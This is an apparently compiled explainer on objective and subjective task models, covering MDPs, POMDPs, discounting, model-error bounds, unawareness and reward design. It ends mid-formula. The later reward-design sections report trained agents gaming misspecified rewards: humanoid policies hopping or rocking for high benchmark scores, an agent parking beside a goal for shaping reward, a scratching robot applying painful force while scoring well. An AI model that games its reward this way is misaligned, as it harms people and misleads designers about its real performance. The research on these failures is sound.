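# Objective and subjective task models: how AI designers and users approximate a task they cannot specify exactly

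## What a task model is, and why there is more than one for the same task

A task model is a formal description of a decision problem. It sets out what can happen, what the decision-maker can observe, what counts as a good result, and how results at different times add up to a single score. Engineers write task models, or have machines learn them from data, so that a computer can work out what to do. People use something similar when they plan a journey or a week's shopping, but they rarely write it down.

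The person's version of a task and the machine's version may differ from each other and from the task as it really is. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) call the ideal description of a task the *objective task model*, and the approximations that a particular human and a particular machine act on *subjective task models*. Both terms are based on the Markov decision process, a standard piece of mathematics that is easiest to learn from a small example.

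### A car chooses a road

A car has to get its driver home from work. The motorway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 50 when it is jammed, which happens on 30% of days. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway isn't visible from the office car park, but the radio carries a traffic report, which is right 80% of the time whether or not there is a jam. These figures are invented, but they are enough to define nearly everything that follows.

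The *states* (S) are the situations the world can be in, described here by where the car is and whether the motorway has a jam. The *actions* (A) are the two roads. The *transition model* (T) gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The *reward function* (R) assigns a number to each state and action, here minus one for every minute on the road. These four items make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the modeller defines the state. It fails, for example, if jams are more common on Fridays and the state leaves out the day of the week. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design among the things that can break an MDP.

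The car does not observe the state itself, so it needs a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. This adds to an MDP a set of possible *observations* (Ω) and an *observation model* (O), the probability of each observation given the true state. Here the observations are the two things the radio might report. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, introduces the MDP as the special case of a POMDP in which the agent observes the state itself.

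An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a *belief state*, a probability for each state it might be in. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition model to the old belief, and the first factor then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Before the report, the car's belief in a jam is 30%. A report of a jam raises it to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, while an all-clear lowers it to about 10%.

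A *policy* (π) is a rule that gives an action for every situation, which in a POMDP means for every belief. The *value* of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it. "Always take the motorway" takes 29 minutes on average, so its value is −29. "Always take the back road" has a value of −30. "Take the motorway unless the radio reports a jam" has a value of about −25.6, and no other policy does better, so it is *optimal*. Q(b, a) is the value of taking action a at belief b and acting optimally afterwards, while V(b) is the value of acting optimally from belief b onwards. When the radio has reported a jam, the back road has a value of −30 and the motorway about −39, so the difference between V and Q for the motorway is the roughly 9 extra minutes the driver can expect from taking it.

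### How rewards add up over time

The reward function covers only one step at a time. As Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, point out, a problem is not fully specified until someone has chosen an *optimality criterion*, the rule that combines the rewards from all the steps into one number. The plain sum is one choice. Another is the discounted sum,

V(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

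where E stands for the expected value and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward a little more for every step of waiting.

The choice can change which route is best, even when the roads, the traffic and what the driver enjoys stay the same. Suppose the driver cares about more than travel time. The back road passes a café, worth 5 points immediately, while the motorway gets the driver home for dinner, worth 8 points two steps later. Dinner is worth more under the plain sum, and also with γ = 0.9, which reduces its value to 6.5. With γ = 0.7, dinner is worth 3.9, so the café route is better.

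The map does not determine the right value of γ. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the choice often depends on the problem, and a value close to 1 is common. Oliehoek and Amato give two reasons for discounting. Rewards may be worth more the sooner they arrive, as with money, or the problem may go on forever, so that discounting is needed to keep the sum of rewards finite. In the second case, γ is a mathematical convenience rather than anyone's view about the future.

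People often discount along a different curve. Under *hyperbolic* discounting a reward t steps away keeps the fraction 1/(1 + kt) of its worth, where a larger k means more impatience. With a constant γ, how two rewards compare depends only on the gap between them. With the hyperbolic curve it depends also on how far off they both are, so a preference can flip as the moment approaches. (Çelikok and colleagues write γ for k, and λ for the ordinary discount factor.)

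### The objective task model and its surrogates

Çelikok and colleagues define the objective task model as a pair, OTM = (M, OPT), where M is a POMDP with the six items (S, A, T, R, Ω, O) from the car example and OPT is an optimality criterion. Many authors put the discount factor in the decision process instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes it in the MDP, and *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) includes it in the POMDP. Keeping OPT separate is useful when describing two agents, because the best route for a driver and a car can differ if their optimality criteria differ, even when their models have the same roads, probabilities and rewards.

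"Objective" makes a fairly narrow claim here. The objective task model is the problem whose exact solution would be the best possible behaviour. It need not be a complete physics of the road. Nor is it free of values, since R and OPT are part of it and between them they fix what counts as good. (Whether every task has such a model is a fair question, and the 2022 paper assumes the answer.)

A task model can be exact and still be too hard to solve in the time available. The rules of chess give a task model that every player knows in full, but a program guaranteed to choose the right move may take 10^50 times too long. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, gives this example.

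For most tasks, nobody has the right model. Çelikok and colleagues state that the objective task model is in general unknown even to the designer of the machine. Oliehoek, in *Interactive Learning and Decision Making*, makes a related point about agents in general: an agent with a complete and accurate model of its environment would only need to plan, but this is rare. Çelikok and colleagues could write down their objective models because they ran their experiments in small simulated worlds, taken or adapted from earlier papers, whose rules they knew in full. A commuter route is harder to model because someone would have to count the traffic jams, and the count would soon be out of date.

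The human, h, and the machine, m, each act on a surrogate for the task. The human has the subjective task model (M_h, OPT_h) and the machine has (M_m, OPT_m). In the paper, the two act as one, forming a "centaur" in which the machine proposes each action and the human may override it.

Suppose the car learned its traffic odds from logs recorded in August, which put the chance of a jam at 10%. The driver sat in two bad jams last week and puts it at 80%. Their models are otherwise the same, including how reliable the radio is. When the radio reports a jam, the car's estimate rises only to 31%. The expected time on the motorway is then slightly over 29 minutes, so the car still takes it. When the radio gives the all-clear, the driver still puts the chance of a jam at 50%, expects the motorway to take 35 minutes, and prefers the back road. Both policies ignore the radio, and each is optimal for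 the model behind it. The value of a policy also depends on the model used to calculate it. The car's policy averages 23 minutes according to the car's model, but 29 on the real road.

The designer also has a picture of the task in their head, for which the paper has no symbol. This picture can easily differ from the machine's model, even though the designer built the machine. The designer may have thought that jams happen on about a quarter of days. The machine's figure of one day in ten came from the August logs, and nobody at the company ever held that view. The designer's picture can also be wrong about the road, so it is not the objective task model either.

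| Picture of the task | Chance of a jam | Best policy under that picture | Real average, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective task model, (M, OPT) | 30% | Follow the radio | 25.6 |
| Task the designer has in mind | 25% | Follow the radio | 25.6 |
| Machine's model, (M_m, OPT_m) | 10% | Always the motorway | 29 |
| Driver's model, (M_h, OPT_h) | 80% | Always the back road | 30 |

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, arrived at a similar scheme from research on machines that plan around a human observer. They too assume a ground-truth model of the task that neither agent knows, and they suggest thinking of it as belonging to nature or to a "true task-specifier" who takes no part in the interaction. These owners suit different parts of the model, since how often the motorway jams is a fact about the world, but a person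 has to decide whether minutes are the right measure.

Çelikok and colleagues call both subjective models "surrogates" because they approximate the same task. This limits how the two can differ, which reduces the range of human models that a machine has to consider. But it is an assumption about people, and the paper tests it only on easy cases, in which the human and the machine share the same states and actions and differ in a single component. A driver who doesn't know that a back road exists would be a harder case, because the driver and the machine may not share the same states and actions.

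Two similar terms can cause confusion. An *objective function* is the quantity that an optimiser maximises, such as the discounted sum above. "Objective" here means "aim", and every task model has an objective function, however mistaken the model. The car's objective function is part of its subjective task model. People who collect human judgements for training AI use *subjective task* to mean one where reasonable people give different answers, such as rating a poem. In "subjective task model", "subjective" means that the model belongs to a particular person or system. The driver and the car each have a subjective model of getting home in the fewest minutes, even though that is not a subjective task.

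### Where the idea comes from

The terms "objective" and "subjective" had a slightly different meaning in earlier research on multi-agent systems. Oliehoek and Amato use "objective" for the perspective of a planner who looks at the whole system and works out policies for all the agents together. They use "subjective" for the perspective of one protagonist agent, for whom the others are part of the environment. The protagonist can treat the others as noise, but this lowers the value of the best available policy and works poorly when the others change their behaviour. It can instead model them explicitly, but if they do the same, the result is an endless series of beliefs about beliefs unless it is cut off at a fixed depth. These older terms describe vantage point rather than accuracy, so an overview of a whole team of robots can have the floor plan wrong even when one robot's partial view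 is correct.

In that book, the problem designer selects the optimality criterion and specifies the environment, and the planning method finds the policies. The designer's specification is treated as the problem itself. Oliehoek and Amato had already argued in 2014, in *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*, that agents often cannot fully know the dynamics and sensors and must learn about them while acting. The 2022 paper builds on the models from that work and assumes that the designer also lacks full knowledge.

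The other source is *computational rationality*, a theory of human behaviour that treats people as doing the best they can, by their own standards and with the minds they have. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) define a problem with three inputs: a machine with limited capacities, an environment to which it has adapted, and a utility function. The solution is the program that yields the most utility when run on that machine, and the theory predicts that people will behave as that program does. This applies Russell and Subramanian's "bounded optimality" to psychology. Lewis and colleagues avoided the better-known label "bounded rationality" because it had come to suggest a rejection of optimality altogether. They also make clear that theorists use optimisation to derive predictions, and need not assume that people perform it themselves.

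With enough freedom to choose the limits and the utility, a researcher can make any behaviour come out rational. The theory is therefore useful only when the researcher commits to the limits in advance and derives predictions that could turn out wrong. It appeals to people who build machines because it helps them predict behaviour. In *Towards machines that understand people*, Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023) argue that a cooperative machine has to predict how its partner will adapt to what the machine does, as well as estimate the partner's present state. A machine that treats its user as merely irrational cannot make that prediction.

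A person's limits need not lie in their task model. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone hunting for a misplaced phone in several seemingly irrelevant places. In their formal version, the person has the right transition and observation models and reasons correctly from them, but corrupted memories of earlier events make the belief state wrong. A wrong task model could produce the same odd behaviour, so a machine meant to help has to work out whether the model or the belief state is at fault. A reminder is enough for the person looking for the phone, but not for a driver who mistakenly believes that the motorway jams four days in five.

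## The ways two task models can differ, and when the difference matters

A driver can take a fast road, which gives a reward of 10 on arrival but −50 if there is an accident, or a slow road, which always gives 8. The true risk of an accident on the fast road is 1%, so its expected reward is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, and it is the better choice. A driver who thinks the risk is 10% values the fast road at only 4 and takes the slow one, losing an average of 1.4 per trip.

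A driver who believes the risk is p values the fast road at 10 − 60p, so the choice flips at p = 1/30, or about 3.3%. A driver who believes the risk is 3% is wrong by a factor of three but still chooses correctly. The loss depends on which side of 1/30 the belief falls, not on how far it is from the truth, so a driver who believes 4% loses the full 1.4, the same as one who believes 90%.

The accident risk is part of the transition model. Errors in the other parts of a task model can also change the best action, though not all in the same way.

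### Observations, rewards and time

In the commuting example, the radio is right about traffic jams 80% of the time, and following it saves 3.4 minutes a day compared with always taking the motorway. A driver who thinks the radio is right only 60% of the time still follows it, because after hearing of a jam they put the chance of one at 39%, which makes the expected time 32 minutes on the motorway, against 30 on the back road. Anyone who puts the radio's accuracy above about 54% does the same. A driver who thinks it no better than a coin toss would ignore it, so they see no reason to switch it on and lose the 3.4 minutes a day.

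An error in the observation model can therefore change how much effort goes into gathering information. In an example from Çelikok and colleagues, a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. If the operator believes the rover's sensor is poor, driving up to every rock to measure it will seem best. If the sensor is in fact good, the rover could measure them all from its starting corner.

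A driver can also have every probability right and count an accident as −600. The fast road is then worth 3.9, and the slow road is better. This driver is less clearly mistaken. Accident records can show whether the risk is 1%, but not how bad an accident would be for a particular driver, so the −50 may be the figure that needs correcting. An observer would also struggle to tell a difference in rewards from a difference in probabilities. A driver who believes in a 1% risk of a −590 accident and a driver who believes in a 10% risk of a −50 accident both value the fast road at 4, and both take the slow one. Accident statistics would change only the second driver's mind.

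Differences in the optimality criterion can stay hidden for a while. Suppose a person can have either a reward of 6 at time 3 or a reward of 10 at time 5. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights 1/(1 + kt) and k = 1, and the machine uses a constant discount factor of 0.95.

| Who judges, and when | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at time 0 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Person, at time 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
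| Person, at time 3 | 6.00 | 3.33 |
| Machine, at time 0 | 5.14 | 7.74 |
| Machine, at time 3 | 6.00 | 9.03 |

At time 0 both prefer the 10, so they would agree if they compared plans then. By time 3 the person prefers the 6. Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal, since someone with a constant discount factor of 0.7 prefers the 6 at every moment.

A little calculus explains where the reversal comes from. For k = 1, the hyperbolic weight is the plain average of γ^t over all discount factors between 0 and 1:

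∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

Other values of k give a weighted average, which Çelikok and colleagues use to compute hyperbolic values from ordinary ones. A hyperbolic discounter's value for a reward is an average of the values that ordinary discounters would give it, from the wholly impatient to the wholly patient. When both rewards are far away, the impatient discounters give almost no value to either, so the patient ones determine the choice. Once the reward of 6 is close, the impatient discounters' values start to affect the choice.

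### Not knowing what is possible

All of these drivers have a number, right or wrong, for everything that matters to the choice, but someone who has never heard of a road has no number for it. Innes and Lascarides (2019) give a medical example in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*. An agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent had no variable for the trait, rather than a low probability for it, so more records of the usual kind would not have helped.

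A gap like this can lead to a worse policy if the best action depends on the missing variable, or if the best policy needs an action the agent doesn't know about. Leaving the variable out may also break the Markov assumption, so that patients who look identical in the agent's records respond differently, apparently at random.

*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) points out that an agent can have well-calibrated confidence within an incomplete task model, so low uncertainty on ordinary measures is no evidence that the task model is complete.

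Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, worked out when an agent can overcome such gaps by itself. They consider unknown states easier to handle than unknown actions. An agent that reaches a new state can explore from there with standard methods if it knows which actions are available. But in their model, an agent can perform only the actions it is aware of, so they add an *explore* action that leaves the world unchanged and may reveal a new action. This helps only an agent that suspects something is missing.

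Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how the chance of a discovery changes as failures mount. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone gets closer with each spot they rule out, while someone looking for a mathematical proof may have more reason to doubt, after each failure, that one exists. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) restates the main result in terms of D(1, t), the chance that attempt number t succeeds when one action is left to find and all earlier attempts have failed. If no attempt is certain to succeed and the chances for all t add up to a finite number, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, but if the sum grows without limit, some algorithm can achieve it.

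For example, if the chance of finding the missing action at attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², the sum of the chances is finite, and the agent has an even chance of searching forever and finding nothing. If the chance is 1/(t + 1), the sum grows without limit, and the probability of having found nothing after T attempts is 1/(T + 1), which shrinks towards zero. Knowing what the missing action is worth doesn't help the agent find it, just as a mathematician may know how valuable a proof that P ≠ NP would be and still not know the proof.

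A better-informed partner can shorten the search. In Innes and Lascarides' method, an expert watches the agent and, if it is doing badly enough, tells it about another action that would have been better at the last step. The agent learns that this action exists and that it is better in at least one situation that looks the same to the agent as the one it was in. The expert doesn't have to list everything the agent is unaware of. The agents in their experiments learned optimal behaviour, but the guarantee requires an expert who is cooperative, never wrong and fully informed about the true task, and most tasks have no such expert.

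An agent that reaches a state it had not foreseen needs an initial estimate of that state's value. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, use the average value of the states the agent already knows. They prove that the reward lost while learning then grows more slowly than the number of attempts at the task, much as it does for the best algorithms that face no unforeseen states. The proof assumes that, with high probability, no unknown state has a higher value than the average known state. This assumption fits their example of a spacecraft leaving its home planet better than it fits a driver who has not yet discovered the best road.

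It is also possible to put a value on the suspicion that something is missing. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an action with a chance ξ of revealing something unforeseeable is worth

ξ v* + (1 − ξ) E,

where E is its ordinary expected value and v* is whatever the agent thinks such a discovery would be worth. Suppose an unexplored lane has an ordinary value of 7 and a 10% chance of leading to a discovery. It beats the fast road's 9.4 only if v* is more than 31. The agent has little to base v* on, because it can't foresee what it would find.

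A more modest step is to list the kinds of information that might be missing. *The Severance Problem* (2026) argues that language models lack facts about a user's health, finances or family, and also don't represent these facts as missing. It proposes listing six aspects of a person's life, each filled in or marked unknown, so that the model has something specific to ask about.

### Differences that change nothing

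Two task models are *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same behaviour. The accident risk on the fast road can take infinitely many values, but beliefs about it fall into only two classes, divided at 1/30. Beliefs about the chance of a jam on the commute fall into three. Below 11% it is best always to take the motorway, between 11% and 67% to follow the radio, and above 67% always to take the back road. The designer's estimate of 25% is in the same class as the true 30%. The car's estimate of 10% is 20 points below the true chance, but only about one point outside the right class.

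A fully observed task with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many ways to assign an action to each state, and therefore finitely many classes of task models. A machine that has to work out a person's task model can then compare a limited set of representatives instead of an infinite range of models. In one simulation, Çelikok and colleagues sorted the simulated humans into six classes.

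Whether an error is harmless depends on the rest of the task. If the slow road improves from 8 to 9, the better choice changes at a risk of 1 in 60, and the driver who still believes the risk is 3% now takes the wrong road.

A related idea guides the design of machines that learn their own models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what planning will use. Many planning methods work by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

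T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

The policy π supplies the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and v is the current estimate of how good each state is. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and set of functions v if, for every policy and function in those sets, the update gives the same result in both models.

In the road example, this requires more than choosing the right road. The driver who believes the accident risk is 3% chooses the right road but values it at 8.2 instead of 9.4. A driver who believes the risk is 2% and values an accident at −20 gets exactly 9.4, even though both figures are wrong.

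As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues tested the principle on small standard tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity and found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to maximize the probability of the observed transitions, especially when capacity was tight. The principle may also help explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

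*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement so that a model only has to give the right value for every policy. Many models can pass this test, and the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in the real environment. Such a model can be wrong in any way about features that don't affect value, such as the background of an image. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the idea to machines that have to reach a goal. The state its model predicts may differ from the real one, as long as both are equally good for reaching that goal.

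A model that is good enough for one goal may be useless for another. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose only reward is at the exit. The best value of a cell d steps from the exit is γ^d, so two models that disagree about which cell a move leads to give the same values if both cells are equally far from the exit. Extra goals can distinguish such models, and Letcher and colleagues prove that with a rich enough set of goals, only one model fits an agent's values. In practice, a few goals were often enough. They recovered almost perfect models of a four-room maze from agents trained on one goal when moves were predictable, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. A machine that does many jobs for its user therefore has less room for harmless errors than one that only chooses between two roads.

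### How much a wrong model can cost

Sometimes nobody knows where the boundaries between the classes lie. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the damage using only the size of the errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard version, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

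V is a policy's value in the real task, and V̂ is its value according to the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for a single step. ε_T is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. A driver who believes the risk of an accident is 3% when it is 1% overestimates the chance of an accident by two percentage points and underestimates the chance of a safe arrival by the same amount, so ε_T is 0.04.

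The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that count. With γ = 0.95 it is 20, which is also the highest value any policy can have. A reward error can recur at every step, so the bound multiplies it by the horizon once. A transition error can also recur at every step, and each time it may put the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the horizon, so the bound multiplies it by the horizon twice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less severe than transition errors. That holds when both errors are small and similar in size, but a designer who misunderstands what the user wants may make a reward error as large as the reward scale allows.

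The lemma bounds how much the value of a single policy can differ between two models. A planner that uses the wrong model may also pick the wrong policy, and the loss can be up to twice the bound, because the planner may underestimate the best policy's value by the full bound and overestimate the chosen policy's value by the same amount.

The bound can be very loose. Take γ = 0.95 and a model with the right rewards. If the model misplaces two percentage points of probability at each step, as the driver who believes 3% does, the bound is 7.6. If it misplaces nine points, as the driver who believes 10% does, the bound is 34, although no value can be above 20. Lobel and Parr traced the problem to the usual proof, which in effect lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than 100%. They instead kept track of how much the two models' predictions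 still overlap, and obtained

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

This bound gives 5.5 and 12.6 for the two cases. No tighter bound is possible from these quantities alone, because in one task the error is exactly this large. In that task, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 at every step, but the model assigns a probability of ε_T/2, at each step, to the agent moving permanently to a state with no reward. This has the same effect on the values as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε_T/2). With the nine-point error, the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.86, so a person who falsely believes they are in constant danger would value the future as a less patient person does.

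Because the analysis is already tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further improvement has to come from changing what models learn to get right. Both bounds assume that the real task and the model have the same states, actions and discount factor, so they don't cover a driver who is unaware of a road or one who discounts hyperbolically.

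The bounds describe the worst case, and the size of an error may be a poor guide to its usual effect. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small simulated world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state matter for the task, and the other six are distractions. The agent succeeded in 97% of attempts with one model and 37% with another, although the models' total errors differed by only 1%. The first model's errors were all in the distractions, while the second had large errors in numbers such as the key's position. Across 55 models, success was weakly correlated with total error (a rank correlation of −0.25) and strongly correlated with error on the six relevant numbers (−0.84).

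A model that often misread a colour succeeded 97% of the time in the first version of the task, where the colour was a distraction, but 82% of the time in a second version, where the colour determined which of two goals was safe.

However, knowing which numbers matter was not always enough. Wang and colleagues made most of the 55 models by adding errors to accurate ones. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that had learned from data. Another model had learned from random moves, in which the agent rarely came across the key. Its average errors were small, but it wrongly predicted that the agent would still not have the key after picking it up. Every plan that led through the door therefore looked hopeless, and the agent never reached the goal.

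## How designers turn an intended task into the machine's task model

Designers usually build a machine's task model in steps. They decide what the machine will record as its state, write a reward function or have the machine learn one, choose a horizon and a discount factor, train the machine, look at what it does, and revise. Each step can leave out part of the intended task. Some of these omissions are deliberate, because a reward that describes the task exactly is often hard to learn from.

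### Describing the situation

The choice of states and actions limits what the designer can reward. If the car's state doesn't include how sharply it brakes, no reward function defined on that state can penalise harsh braking. The chosen states and actions can also go out of date. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that reward design assumes that the states and actions are stable over time and match how the domain works. If the city turns one lane of the motorway into a toll lane, a reward of minus one per minute may still match what the driver wants, but the car has no action for taking the toll lane.

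### Writing the reward

A designer who wants a car to drive well has to express that goal in numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list eight things that might matter, among them progress, collisions, fuel, the law and the passengers' experience. The designer has to measure each one and decide how to trade them off against each other. To see how designers do this, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on automated driving with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They examined ten of the reward functions closely, mostly by writing to their designers.

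They first compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score. This can happen when the points a car earns for driving halfway outweigh the penalty for crashing.

A reward function that passes this test can still tolerate far too much risk. The driver in the earlier example got 10 for arriving and −50 for an accident, which seemed reasonable for choosing between two roads. But if staying at home is worth 0, driving is worth 10 − 60p at an accident risk of p, so the driver should set off whenever the risk is below one in six. For the driver to stay at home at any risk above one in 100,000, an accident would have to count as about −1,000,000. Knox and colleagues did a similar calculation for the nine reward functions and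 compared the results with US accident figures. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the most cautious would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

A small penalty for crashing can help early in training, when a car crashes a lot and may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

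To speed up learning, designers also reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Thirteen of the 19 papers used this technique, known as *reward shaping*. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaped rewards in the closely studied group discussed such a guarantee. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

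Even a small reward for reaching an intermediate state can completely change the best policy. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 100 points but then puts the machine out of action for 99 steps, so it averages at most about 1 point per step. If the designer adds 5 points per step for standing next to the goal, because that is a useful place to be, the machine's best policy is to stand there forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case of this kind and traces the error to a confusion between reward and value. Standing next to the goal already has a high value because the machine can go on to reach the goal, and the planner takes that into account without any extra reward.

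### Choosing a horizon and a discount factor

A car journey has an end, so there is usually no reason in the task itself to discount rewards. Nearly all the papers that Knox and colleagues studied discounted them anyway, because this helps the learning algorithms. Discounting gives the machine a different optimality criterion from the designer's, and the size of the difference depends on the length of a time step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a minute away keeps 55% of its value at one step per second, but only 0.2% at ten steps per second. Only one of the ten papers reported its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a trip.

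The discount factor, γ, also affects which reward functions work. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many time steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.07). With one function, agents went without hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps when γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

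### Training, inspecting and revising

Training would fall short of the intended behaviour even if the reward were perfect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard division of this shortfall into three errors. *Approximation error* arises because the model may be too small to represent the best behaviour, *estimation error* because the training data are only a sample of what the machine will face, and *optimisation error* because the search for the best model stops before finding it. Only estimation error changes the task, since developers who train a car on August traffic logs, for example, are in effect training it to drive in August.

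A designer who inspects the result sees how a machine of one ability behaves in the situations tested. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports thresholds of capability at which an agent's behaviour changes and its true reward drops sharply, so a reward function that gave good results with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one. Testing only the situations that look hardest is also not enough. In experiments with simulated designers, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) found that some of the most informative tests looked easy. In one, the automated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Designers can also compare a person's preferences between behaviours with those that the reward function implies. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure for this, with the caveat that it can mislead if the person's answers don't reflect what they really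 believe.

Most designers then revise by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, spend an hour choosing a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water game. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 point for each step without hunger and nothing otherwise, yet 29 of the 30 participants tried something more elaborate.

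When the food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy was correct for 25 of the 30 final reward functions. When they were in opposite corners, it was correct for only 14. The main cause was that most participants (83%) rated each state by itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The participant had put the states in a sensible-looking order without working out which policy these rewards would make optimal. The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 on most steps, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

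Participants also fitted their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and ended with one that was right in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One better result was enough to fail this test, so failing was fairly easy. The study also covers only one small game, whose true score everyone knew. On a real road, the designer would have been unsure of the true score too.

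### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In a typical method, the model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. A program trains a policy with each, and the model revises the best reward function based on the results. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a robot arm had to press a button, and the first eight reward functions led to success rates from 0% to 89%.

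These methods look for

R* ∈ argmax_R E[ F(A(R)) ],

where A(R) is the policy that training with the reward function R produces, and F is the score by which the designer judges that policy. The best R need not look like F, because its purpose is to help a particular algorithm learn. The score F now has to express what the designer wants, and F is usually a surrogate too.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods on the same training budget and examines how the high-scoring policies behave. On tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. Scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well, so the problem was the benchmark's reward rather than the training. In another simulation, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well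 even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the score on simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly on the humanoid tasks (0.26). There were only two raters, both members of the research team. The 3-kilonewton force, however, was measured, so it doesn't depend on their opinion. It is hard to see on video, so a language model that judges videos in place of a person could easily miss it.

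### Treating the written reward as evidence

A machine need not take its reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that it should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind. (This assumes that there is one true reward to infer, which some researchers dispute.) They suppose that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

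P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w*·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(w̃, M̃) ] )

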